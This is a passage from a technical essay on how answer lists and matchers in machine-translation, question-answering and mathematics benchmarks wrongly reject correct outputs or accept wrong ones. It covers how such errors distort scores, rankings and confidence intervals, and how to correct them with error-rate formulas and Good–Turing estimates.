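If the last rule also accepted number words, it would match "drei Meilen", but it would still miss a phrase such as "3 englische Meilen" (3 English miles). For currencies, the rule has to accept the symbol on either side of the amount, because English writers put "$" before it and German writers usually put "€" after it. A reasonable compromise for German units is to apply the strict rule to abbreviations and to "Meter", and to let a distinctive word like "Meilen" match anywhere.

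The air-miles example passes the first two rules because neither checks where in the sentence the match occurs. Ferrando and colleagues ignore position on purpose, arguing that overall quality metrics are better at judging word order. This does little harm in their tests, where each source sentence contains only one property value. It would matter in a sentence with two, such as one that prices a hotel at 80 euros and a flight at 120 dollars. A translation that swaps the currencies still contains both, so it passes both searches.

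Dahan and colleagues deal with position by aligning the two texts. A program finds the words in the translation that correspond to the source term, and the matcher checks only those. In the running example, it would compare "km" with "Meilen" and "mi", and would not check the word "mit". When the alignment looks doubtful, a language model picks out the corresponding words instead. One of the researchers checked 100 alignments and found 96 correct. That is good, but in a test where systems pass 95% of the items, a 4% alignment error rate is nearly as large as the 5% failure rate the test is meant to measure.

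### Spaces, separators and word endings

Many false rejections come from differences that no reader would care about. For example, French uses a narrow space in large numbers and before "€", which won't match an ordinary space. Converting every kind of space to an ordinary one before the comparison is safe, but deleting all spaces can create false matches, because "im Iran" becomes "imiran", which contains "mi".

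Separators need the same care. A matcher that removed points and commas from both texts would treat 24.70 and 2,470 as the same number, a pair that Raunak and colleagues use as their example of an error. The tester also cannot simply add the source number to the list of accepted forms, because 123.456 means a little over 123 in English but more than 123 thousand in German.

Inflection is the biggest difficulty in many languages. The tester can list every inflected form, such as "Millimeter" and "Millimetern", or store only the dictionary form (the lemma) and have a program reduce the output's words to lemmas before comparing. In the English texts Dahan and colleagues studied, the exact glossary forms made up only 62 to 63% of the term occurrences their program found. Comparing lemmas raised this to between 82 and 87%, and the generated variants supplied the rest. The true shares may be lower,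 because nobody knows how many occurrences the program missed.

Comparing lemmas hides wrong endings, which is fine for a test of units but would defeat the purpose of a grammar test. *TermJudge* also ignores articles, hyphens and accents, because it tests the choice of term, not its spelling.

Even with lemmas, professional translations don't always match the list. The 2026 terminology task at WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, scored human reference translations the same way as the systems' output. Liao and Melero report that the references contained the prescribed term in 96.4% of cases on average, with 99.1% for Spanish to Basque and 93.6% for English to Polish. Like Polish, Basque has many word endings, so inflection probably doesn't explain the lower Polish figure.

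One system scored 97.2% in Polish, higher than the human translation. This may be partly because the glossary translates both "boot lid" and "trunk lid" as "klapa bagażnika". If a sentence mentions both, its translation has to repeat the phrase to match the glossary, and a human translator would naturally vary it.

The gap is larger in the French texts. Dahan and colleagues found that human translators used the glossary's term in 81.5% of the occurrences they could check in research papers, and in 72.3% in conference talks. Four language models given the glossary in their prompts scored between 85 and 89% on the papers and between 78 and 87% on the talks, mostly because they used the listed term where a person had chosen a synonym.

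## What a missing answer does to the score

Even professional translators sometimes choose a wording that isn't on the list, so part of any system's failure rate may come from gaps in the list rather than the system's mistakes. A tester who knows how often the matcher makes each kind of mistake can work out the size of that part.

### From the true rate to the measured one

Let *p* be the system's true success rate, the share of its outputs that are correct on the tested property. The false rejection rate *r* is the share of correct outputs that the matcher fails, and the false acceptance rate *a* is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. The measured pass rate *q* adds up the correct outputs that the matcher recognises and the incorrect ones that it lets through:

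*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose a system translates the unit correctly in 900 of 1,000 sentences. If *r* is 5%, the matcher fails 45 of those and passes 855. If *a* is 2%, it also passes 2 of the 100 wrong translations. The measured pass rate is 85.7%, though the true rate is 90%.

Solving the equation for *p* recovers the true rate from the measured one:

*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*)

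In the example, (0.857 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.02) = 0.90. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, language models that decide whether an output is correct. The paper uses the medical terms sensitivity (1 − *r* here) and specificity (1 − *a*).

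The two kinds of mistake cancel out when *p* equals *a*/(*a* + *r*). Scores are too high for systems below that point and too low for those above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, for which the point is 75%. A list usually rejects right answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. If *r* is 5% and *a* is 2%, the point is 29%, so the list gives too low a score to almost any system good enough to be worth testing.

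An error of a few percentage points matters more to the failure rate than to the pass rate. In the example, 45 of the 143 failed outputs (31%) were correct. As a system improves, false rejections make up a larger share of its failures, so the failures become less informative to the developer. For a system with a true success rate of 99%, the same *r* would produce about 50 false rejections and only 10 real errors per 1,000 sentences, so more than four in five failures would be false rejections.

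### Whether rare answers can be ignored

Ferrando and colleagues admit that the lists they got from ChatGPT lacked some rare translations. They argue that this hardly affects pass rates, because systems seldom produce rare translations.

The argument is right that each form's share of the system's own correct outputs matters, not the number of forms on the list. A list can omit nine of ten acceptable forms and still have an *r* near zero if the system nearly always uses the tenth. But the conclusion depends on several further assumptions.

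One condition is that the missing forms are rare in total as well as individually. If ten missing forms each appear in 1% of correct outputs, then *r*, the share of correct outputs that use a missing form, is 10%.

A form that is rare in the language can still be common in a system's output. People vary their wording, but a translation system usually picks whichever wording it rates most probable, so it can use an unusual form almost every time. If a system has learned to abbreviate "miles" as "mi", a list without "mi" will mark most of its correct translations wrong, even if few Germans write it that way.

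A comparison between systems also requires *r* to be about the same for each of them. If it is, and *a* is too, every score shifts by the same rule and the order stays the same. If it isn't, a better system can come out behind a worse one. In this made-up example, neither system has any false acceptances:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 95% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 2% |
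| Measured pass rate | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| Corrected with each system's own false rejection rate | 95% | 90% |
| Corrected with the average rate, 6% | 91.0% | 93.8% |

System A is five points better than the other system but scores almost three points lower. The order flips once A's false rejection rate passes about 7%. Applying the same correction to both systems, as in the last row, doesn't help because it divides both scores by the same number, which leaves the wrong system ahead and slightly widens the gap.

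*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with judge models. Two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered benchmark biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Two judge models put Qwen ahead, by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates increased Qwen's false lead to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, and also rated Gemma too low overall. A matcher with a fixed list makes different mistakes, but unequal error rates distort its comparisons in the same way.

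### What Ferrando and colleagues found when they checked

Ferrando and colleagues tested their lists by reading the verdicts. For English to Spanish, they drew 100 passes and 100 fails at random for each property and marked which verdicts were wrong. For most properties few were. But for units, large numbers and currencies, a significant number of the fails were correct translations, so the answers missing from those lists can't all have been rare ones. (The contrastive pairs for idioms did much worse in a similar check, mainly through false acceptance.)

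Ferrando and colleagues then added the missing answers, removed the wrong ones and drew new samples, in which the error rates were negligible. The systems' pass rates for the three troublesome properties had generally risen. The researchers concluded that even the unrepaired lists rank the systems reasonably well.

Because they sampled passes and fails separately, they measured the share of fails that were wrong, which is a different number from *r*. Suppose 40 of 100 sampled fails turn out to be correct, and no passes are wrong. If the pass rate is 95%, the wrong fails make up 2% of all outputs and *r* is about 2%. If the pass rate is 60%, they make up 16% of all outputs and *r* is 21%. The tester can correct the score by adding the wrong fails back, which gives true success rates of 97% and 76%. But the same 40% can't be applied to another system. In the earlier example, a matcher with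 a fixed *r* produced fails that were 31% wrong for one system and over 80% wrong for a better one. Lee and colleagues make the same point about judge models, and recommend estimating error rates separately for correct and incorrect outputs because those rates don't depend on how accurate the system is. With a list, even *r* can change from system to system, because systems differ in the wordings they use most.

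Reading fails is still a very good way to repair a list, because they include every false rejection and the most damaging gaps show up first. A missing form that causes 5% of the fails has less than a 1% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 fails. A form that causes 1% of them has a 37% chance of being absent, but if a tenth of outputs fail, it affects only one output in a thousand. Ferrando and colleagues' argument about rare answers is much stronger after a round of repair.

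The evidence on how systems rank is weaker because it covers only three properties in one language pair and six systems, four of which belong to two model families (M2M and NLLB). Related models probably produce similar wordings, so a missing answer would tend to lower their scores equally.

The commercial system, which writes Spanish whole numbers with a comma, is the exception. If its true success rate under a more permissive rule were 95%, about the same as the weakest open-source systems' scores, its measured score of about 86% would imply a false rejection rate of 9.5%. That is nearly the same as system A's rate in the table above.

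Reading the verdicts might not have exposed this, because the annotators judge by the same specification as the list. The writing guide of INEGI, Mexico's national statistics institute, separates groups of three digits with a space, as in "724 453 millones de pesos", but requires a comma on social media. For a Mexican social media post, the commercial system's format would be correct and "12.577" would not. An audit can find answers missing from the list under the chosen rule, but it can't show that the rule suits the wrong country.

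The same system also scored only 16.5 to 20.9% on large numbers in Japanese, where every other system scored between 36 and 53%. It had the best overall quality scores in that language, so the low score is at least as likely to come from a number format missing from the candidate list as from real errors. Ferrando and colleagues don't explain the result, and they repaired only the Spanish lists.

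### Whether false rejection is the safer mistake

Ferrando and colleagues say that if a test must make mistakes, false rejections are generally preferable, because they can't make a system look stronger than it is and because a low score prompts developers to investigate and quickly find the missing answers. The strength of this argument depends on what the test is for.

Preferring false rejections to false acceptances is easiest to justify when a test decides whether a system may be released. False rejections take up some time, but a long list of them is at least visible, while a false acceptance can put a faulty system in front of users. If a matcher caught only a fifth of the wrong outputs, a system that fails one time in ten would score 98%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model about that weak, which monitored AI agents that carry out transactions. The paper concludes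 that a failure rate near zero from such a judge is no evidence of the true rate.

But a release test with many false rejections may never pass any system. If the test requires a score of 98% and *r* is 5%, even a perfect system scores only 95%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) solves this by converting the required true rate into a required score, using error rates estimated from a small set of human-checked outputs. In the notation used here, a required true rate *T* becomes a required score of *a* + (1 − *r* − *a*)*T*. With *T* at 98%, *r* at 5% and *a* at 1%, the required score is 93.1%.

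This lower threshold is safe only for systems with the same *r*. A system that uses only listed answers would reach 93.1% with a true success rate of about 93%, five points below the requirement. So developers who respond to false rejections by lowering the threshold can end up releasing a bad system.

For ranking systems, false rejections are no safer than false acceptances, because understating system A's score has the same effect on the comparison as overstating system B's. All that matters is whether the errors affect both systems equally. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of every system's correct outputs ranks systems better than one that wrongly rejects 10% of one system's and none of another's.

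The argument is partly right for debugging. Developers read fails and rarely read passes, so they will discover a missing answer long before they discover that "mi" matches inside "mit". But this assumes that somebody looks. A very low score for a strong system attracts attention, as the commercial system's did, but a drop from 93% to 90% surprises nobody and could go unexamined for years.

It also assumes that the fails contain enough real errors to be worth reading, which is why Raunak and colleagues preferred missing some errors to rejecting correct translations. In 100,000 news sentences, their seven programs found 318 errors by Google's system, 54 by Amazon's and 25 by Microsoft's. If the programs had wrongly rejected 1% of correct translations, a developer at Microsoft would have read about 40 correct translations for every real error, and would probably have stopped reading. Ferrando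 and colleagues' fails contained far more real errors. On Spanish decimals, for example, the six systems passed between 24% and 76% of the time.

(Developers who train a model on the verdicts have a further reason to fear false rejections, since each one penalises a correct answer.)

### When to add an answer to the list

Adding an answer can only turn fails into passes. Some of those outputs will be correct, which is the purpose of adding it, and others may be wrong. Let *u* be the number of correct outputs that the new entry recovers and *w* the number of wrong outputs that it admits. The tester should add the entry if

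*u* × (cost of a false rejection) > *w* × (cost of a false acceptance).

Suppose a list of accepted German terms for miles contains only "Meilen". In 1,000 outputs, 920 correctly use that word, 30 correctly use "mi", and 50 wrongly use kilometres. Of those 50, 12 also contain the letters "mi", for example in "mit". The tester is considering adding "mi" to the list.

| How the matcher looks for "mi" | Correct outputs recovered | Wrong outputs admitted | If both mistakes cost the same | If a false acceptance costs three times as much |
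|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the text | 30 | 12 | Add (30 > 12) | Leave out (30 < 36) |
| Only directly after digits | 30 | 0 | Add | Add |

The true success rate is 95%. Without "mi" the measured rate is 92%, with a plain search for "mi" it is 96.2%, and with the stricter search it is exactly 95%. So when a new entry matches wrong outputs, the tester should try to fix the matcher before considering dropping the entry.

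The rule takes little work to apply, because the tester reruns the matcher on saved outputs and reads only those whose verdict has changed, at most 42 in this example. After removing an entry, such as "Dollar" from a list meant only for US dollars, the tester makes the same comparison and reads the outputs that changed from pass to fail.

How much worse one mistake is than the other depends on the purpose of the test. For a medical translation system awaiting release, it seems reasonable to count the worse mistake at least three times as heavily. For an estimate of the pass rate, the two mistakes count equally.

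If a team ranking several systems collects missing answers only from its own system's fails, it will add that system's usual wordings to the list and leave out its competitors'. Its system's *r* will fall while theirs stay the same, which caused the reversal in the first table. The tester should therefore read a similar number of fails from every system, then rescore all the systems with the finished list.

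### Estimating what the list still misses

After a round of repair, the tester can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much is still missing from the list, based on the outputs already read. Suppose the tester has checked 200 correct outputs for one unit and listed every form in them. If six of those forms appeared only once, an estimated 6/200 = 3% of the system's future correct outputs will use a form that isn't listed.

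To see why, we can set aside one of the 200 outputs at random and check whether its form appears among the other 199. There is a 3% chance that it doesn't, because six of the 200 outputs have a unique form. The next output is in almost the same position relative to the 200 already collected, so the chance that its form is new is also about 3%. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact result that the expected share of outputs with a unique form among *n* + 1 equals the expected probability that, after *n* outputs, the next one has a new form.

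Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). Software testers also use it. *STADS* (2018) applies it to testing with random inputs, to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new.

Capture-recapture, the method for comparing two people's lists, estimates how many acceptable answers exist. Good–Turing estimates how often the missing ones will come up, which is what *r* measures. These two quantities can differ widely. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), a language model answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once, so the Good–Turing estimate of what was missing is 3/15 = 20%. In the worked example based on these answers,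 the true figure is 21%, from 21 further meanings with a 1% chance each. A list of the six observed meanings would contain 22% of the 27 possible meanings but cover 79% of the answers.

So the tester also can't easily use the estimate to work out how many forms are missing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a simple conversion that divides the number of forms seen by the estimated coverage. Here it would give 6/0.8 = 7.5 forms instead of 27, because it works only when all forms are about equally common.

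An estimate based on six forms is imprecise. Esty (1983), in *A Normal Limit Law for a Nonparametric Estimator of the Coverage*, worked out how much it varies, and the software library scikit-bio gives the resulting 95% interval as

*F*₁/*N* ± 1.96√*W*, where *W* = [*F*₁(*N* − *F*₁) + 2*NF*₂]/*N*³.

*N* is the number of outputs, *F*₁ the number of forms seen once and *F*₂ the number seen twice. If four forms appeared twice in the 200 outputs, the interval is 3% ± 3.6 points, so the missing share could be between 0% and 6.6%. When no form appears only once or twice, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is misleading because a form that the system uses 1% of the time still has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 outputs.

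The method also requires the outputs to be independent draws from the same source, a condition that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states explicitly. Two hundred sentences built on one template would give the system too little chance to vary its wording, so the estimate would be too low. Outputs from one system also don't show how another tends to word its outputs.

Mixing property values causes the opposite problem. If a value occurs in only one sentence, its form appears only once, so the estimate for that value is always 100%. In Ferrando and colleagues' test of decimals, which had about 769 different numbers in 1,000 sentences, nearly every translated number would be unique and the estimate would be useless. Counting formats instead of exact strings avoids this, because "4200,4" and "154,32" then both count as "decimal comma, no thousands separator".

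### Averages and error bars

The choice of average also affects how much a missing answer lowers the score. In Ferrando and colleagues' test sentences, some property values appear many times and others only once, so a plain pass rate would depend heavily on how well a system handles the few common values. The researchers therefore use a *macro pass rate*, calculating the pass rate for each value separately and then averaging those rates so that each value counts equally.

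Suppose a currency test has 90 sentences about euros and one each about ten other currencies. If a system gets all the euro sentences and half of the others right, its plain pass rate is 95/100 = 95%, while its macro pass rate is (1 + 5)/11 = 55%. If a correct sentence about the Norwegian krone were marked wrong because of a missing answer, the plain rate would fall by one point and the macro rate by nine.

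With a macro pass rate, the list for a currency that appears once needs as much care as the list for the euro. Ferrando and colleagues' test had about 52 currencies, so one bad list could lower a system's score by nearly two points. An audit that samples outputs at random will mostly contain common values, so its *r* applies to the plain pass rate. To correct a macro pass rate, the tester has to find *r* for each value and average the results.

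The macro rate is a sensible choice for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't predict how often users will see an error, because users write about euros far more often than about most other currencies.

Ferrando and colleagues also use the bootstrap to give a confidence interval for each score. They draw 1,000 results at random from the 1,000 actual results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the pass rate. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. To compare two systems, they draw the same sentences for both and count how often each has the higher pass rate. They treat a difference as significant if one system has the higher rate in 95% of the draws.

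The interval shows how much the score depends on which sentences were in the test. It doesn't cover mistakes in the list, because an output that the matcher wrongly fails is failed in every draw. On 1,000 sentences, system A from the first table would get an interval of about 83 to 88%, far below its true rate of 95%. If its results and system B's were unrelated from sentence to sentence, B would win in about 96% of the draws, and the tester would declare the worse system significantly better. More sentences make this worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong score. With 100,000, A's interval would be 85.3 to 85.7%.

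Lee and colleagues simulated the same problem with their judge that wrongly accepts 30% of answers and wrongly rejects 10%. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true rate, except at the few accuracy levels where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time, because Lee and colleagues included the uncertainty in the error rates themselves. Their formula for the variance of the corrected rate, in the notation used here, is

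[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁]/(1 − *r* − *a*)²,

where *n* is the number of test sentences, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs that people have checked. Fiedler recommends that anyone reporting an interval say which of these sources of uncertainty it includes, and that anyone comparing systems check the error rates of each one separately.

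Doing so takes a lot of checking. Suppose people check 200 correct outputs from each of the two systems in the first table and find exactly the false rejection rates given there. If the matcher is known to make no false acceptances, the corrected rates are 95% ± 5 points for A and 90% ± 2.7 points for B. The difference is 5 ± 5.7 points, so the tester still can't be confident that A is better. With 1,000 checked outputs each, it would be 5 ± 3.8 points, but people would have read about as many outputs as the whole test contains. It is better to use the first 200 to find missing forms and add them to the list, because a false rejection rate of 10% usually comes from a few common forms, and adding those leaves little to correct.

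## Rejected correct answers in question answering and mathematics

Grading in question answering and mathematics depends on stored answers even more than translation testing does. Researchers in both fields have measured how often it rejects correct outputs, and the rates are often far above the 5 or 10% used in the examples so far.

### Exact match and aliases

A question-answering benchmark usually stores one or a few short answers to each question. Under *exact match*, an output passes only if the whole output equals a stored answer after the program lowercases both and removes punctuation and articles. This is stricter than searching the output for a stored answer, so it also rejects a full sentence that contains the right answer.

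*What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the example of a question about who runs Apple. The stored answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so a model that answered "Tim Cook" got no credit. The paper automatically adds aliases to stored answers from Freebase, a large database of people, places and things. For "Sun Life Stadium", it adds the aliases Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park, Pro Player Stadium, Dolphins Stadium and Land Shark Stadium.

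The table shows what this did to one system's scores on three benchmarks. For TriviaQA, the aliases came from Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | Stored answers per question | Score with original list | Score with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| SQuAD | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9% | 19.6% |

TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are names. Si and colleagues read 50 newly accepted answers from each benchmark and judged 48, 50 and 47 correct (in table order). The longer lists therefore caused few wrong answers to be accepted.

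An alias can still be wrong for a particular question. The stored answer to one SQuAD question about the semi-official nickname of Everton football club is "the people's club". "Everton F.C." is another name for the club, but it doesn't answer the question. When Si and colleagues used aliases to find extra training passages, 16 of 50 sampled SQuAD examples were wrong, often for this reason.

On Natural Questions, an answer list more than seven times as long raised the score by only 1.5 points. Most of the correct answers missing from that benchmark are of other kinds.

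### What the lists missed

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, ran 12 systems on 301 questions from a version of Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 different answers without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements. The false rejection rate in the last column below is one minus the ratio of the exact-match score to the human score, assuming that exact match accepted no wrong answers.

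| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Implied false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, given only the question | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, given 64 worked examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| EMDR², the best system on exact match | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI language model that answered from memory, often in full sentences. The other systems searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. With 64 examples in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked first of the 12 systems when people judged the answers and second to last when exact match was used.

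The examples more than doubled the model's exact-match score, raising it by 21 points, but raised its score from human judges by only 4. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from copying the benchmark's style of answer.

Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had not.

| Why the answer was missed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "citizens" for "ordinary citizens" |
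| The question has many answers | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| More or less precise than the stored answer | 15.0% | "1960" for "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong stored answer | About 14% | Mexico's largest ethnic group stored as "K'iche'" |

They also have a category for numbers with the same or nearly the same value, such as "about 3.99 degrees" for "3.97 degrees".

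Different names for the same person or thing made up only 9.3% of the 493, which helps explain why aliases helped so little on Natural Questions. Another 10.1% were longer explanations that contained the stored answer word for word, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995", so a plain text search would have passed them. But no list could include every correct answer to a question that asks for an example of a government monopoly, and a better matcher doesn't help when the stored answer is wrong.

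The number of false rejections among the 493 depends on the specification. Kamalloo and colleagues treat "the 16th century" as equivalent to "1524". *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts stricter rules from quiz competitions, including the television show *Jeopardy!*. These rules require exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation, so "18 feet" fails when the stored height of a giraffe is "16-20 feet". They also reject "Europe" as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the stored answer is "France". Under these rules, some of the answers that Kamalloo and colleagues accepted would count as wrong.

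An easy improvement is to store patterns instead of fixed strings. For example, the pattern `(July 4, )?1960` matches both "July 4, 1960" and "1960". Kamalloo and colleagues tested an older benchmark of 444 questions whose answers are such patterns. The automatic scores were on average 9.9 points below the human scores, compared with 24 points for exact match on Natural Questions. The automatic scores also ranked the systems in the same order as the human scores, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. These results are partly due to the choice of questions, because the benchmark's makers had already removed the ambiguous and outdated ones.

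The problem persists with newer models. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested two of them on three question-answering benchmarks. Exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Searching for the stored answer anywhere in the output reduced the false rejections to 19 but accepted 2 of the wrong answers. On a collection of mostly longer answers from older systems, exact match rejected 82% of correct answers and the search rejected 28%.

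These errors can also lead a developer to a bad decision. Feng and colleagues had the models rate their confidence in each answer, then used exact match to fit and choose rules for adjusting that confidence. Because exact match marked so many correct answers wrong, the chosen rules lowered the confidence of correct answers too far. In an application that showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence, the adjustment would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. In a second experiment with new questions, the harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

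### Asking questions with one answer

A benchmark's makers can choose questions that need only a short list of correct answers, instead of lengthening the list. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark whose questions must each have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" breaks this rule because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct, so the writer has to ask "which city" or "which company". The writer also has to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date". A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if the two answers matched.

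This targets two causes that made up over a third of the misses in Kamalloo and colleagues' study: questions with many answers and answers at different levels of precision. It doesn't remove them completely. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. When 1,218 were left, they removed 101 (8%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources supported different answers. The rate in the original benchmark was probably lower, because earlier steps had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A question with a faulty stored answer is likely to be one of those.

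They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. The stored longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738 degrees, and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 passes. On the same 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses more people to find faulty questions. Four people who had not written or reviewed a question answered it without help. When an answer differed from the stored one, a reviewer decided whether the person had made a mistake or the question or stored answer was faulty. The makers dropped the 20% of draft questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. On the 136 questions they kept, 50 of the 544 answers were still wrong, but the reviewer attributed none of these to ambiguity. This check suits questions that anyone can answer in a minute, but not questions about obscure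 facts like those in SimpleQA, because most people would not know the answers.

Another approach is to restrict the form of the answer. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models answer each item by filling in a fixed form. Of the 228 answer fields, 188 take a number or a yes or no, 14 offer a published set of options, and 26 take free text. On the items with free text, cleaning up the wording automatically would change 20 of the 458 answers marked wrong to right, about 4%. The true share of correct answers marked wrong could be higher, since a clean-up program won't recognise every paraphrase. Fixed options make guessing easier, because a model that picks at random from four will be right a quarter of the time.

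Even multiple-choice grading needs a list of acceptable answer forms. *Medmarks* (2026), which presents a collection of medical tests, reports that models sometimes chose the right option but were marked wrong because they ignored the requested format. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes wrote a paragraph. The new grading program accepts the option's letter, its exact text or both together. It also tries to handle negation, since an answer that rules out option B still contains the letter B.

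Some current benchmarks no longer check short free answers against a list of accepted ones. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese financial exams, uses a judge model that accepts any mathematically or legally equivalent wording.

### Equal expressions in mathematics

In mathematics, a rule replaces the list of acceptable answers. The benchmark stores one reference answer, and the acceptable set contains every expression equal to it. For one half, that includes 1/2, 0.5, 2/4 and infinitely many others. The set still depends on the instructions, because 2/4 is wrong if the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms.

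The matcher, usually called an answer checker, first finds the final answer in the output, often inside a box that the prompt asked for. It then rewrites the answer and the reference in a standard form. Finally, it tests whether they are equal by comparing strings, comparing numerical values or using algebra software.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests these checkers without human judgments. A program rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its value, for example by adding a space or replacing a fraction with an equal decimal. If the checker rejects the rewrite, that is a false rejection. Other rewrites change the value, for example by adding one to a whole number, and accepting one of those is a false acceptance.

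Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were artificial and the rest came from well-known mathematics datasets. Four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts. Two of them are settings of the Math-Verify software library. The default setting reads answers in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use, and the other reads plain expressions. The third checker, from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies up the strings and compares them. The fourth tries an exact comparison, then a numerical one, then algebra.

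| Checker | Equal rewrites accepted, in forms it claims to handle | Accepted out of all 31,266 equal rewrites | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math strings | 95.2% | 87% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Exact, numerical, then algebra | 87.3% | 87% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

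Xin's main result is the range in the first column of figures, 53.8% to 95.2%. This range excludes forms that a checker doesn't claim to handle, which is fair to the programmers but means the four checkers were tested on different forms. The next column includes the excluded forms, using the rejection rates Xin lists for them. The string checker then loses its lead, because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The plain-expression setting falls to 42%.

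The second comparison is more relevant to a benchmark score, since a system loses the point either way. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on half of the rewrites, so a published score can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report.

The most common cause of failure was a minor difference in spacing or punctuation. Both Math-Verify settings accept `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX code for one half, but reject the same code followed by a full stop or a line break. If the default setting ignored these differences, its acceptance rate would rise from 79.9% to 98.6%. Earlier reports had attributed the failures to the difficulty of reading LaTeX, which would take far more work to fix.

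The fourth checker accepted every equal rewrite it could read, but crashed or gave no verdict on the other 12.7%. A test that counts a crash as a fail would treat these as false rejections.

This checker was also the only one to accept answers that were off by one. It accepts a number if its relative difference from the reference is at most 0.0001, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin added one to each of 1,287 whole-number references. The checker rejected every answer whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted the other 206.

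The overall rate of 16% doesn't show this pattern. A tolerance makes sense for a rounded decimal, but when the answer is a count, it can accept a wrong number such as 10,001. *SimpleQA Verified* avoids this problem by giving each question its own range.

### Why real outputs give different rates

Xin's percentages don't predict how many correct answers a real system will lose. Half of the equal rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, and no system divides its answers among the 43 kinds of rewrite in the same proportions. For example, a full stop at the end can cause a correct answer to be rejected, so a system could lose anywhere from none to almost all of its correct answers this way, depending on how often it adds one.

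Real outputs also contain differences that Xin did not test, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Xin describes the audit's rejection rates as a lower bound on the rate for real outputs, which another study estimates at about 38%. The audit's rates can't be a lower bound in general, because the plain-expression setting rejected 46% of the rewrites it was supposed to handle.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three rule-based checkers rejected correct answers, using real answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. A language model labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. The checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset, while more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, one of the checkers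 rejected 53% of correct answers.

False rejection was also more common for stronger models, probably because they solve harder problems, which have more complicated answers. Comparing a strong model with a weak one would therefore understate the gap between them.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyV* that a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers from one model, of which 38.5% were correct. This percentage is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' much lower figure, which is a share of correct answers. The model had answered about 250,000 problems four times each. If nearly all the other answers were correct, the 87,000 false rejections come to about 10% of all correct answers, close to Huang and colleagues' figure.

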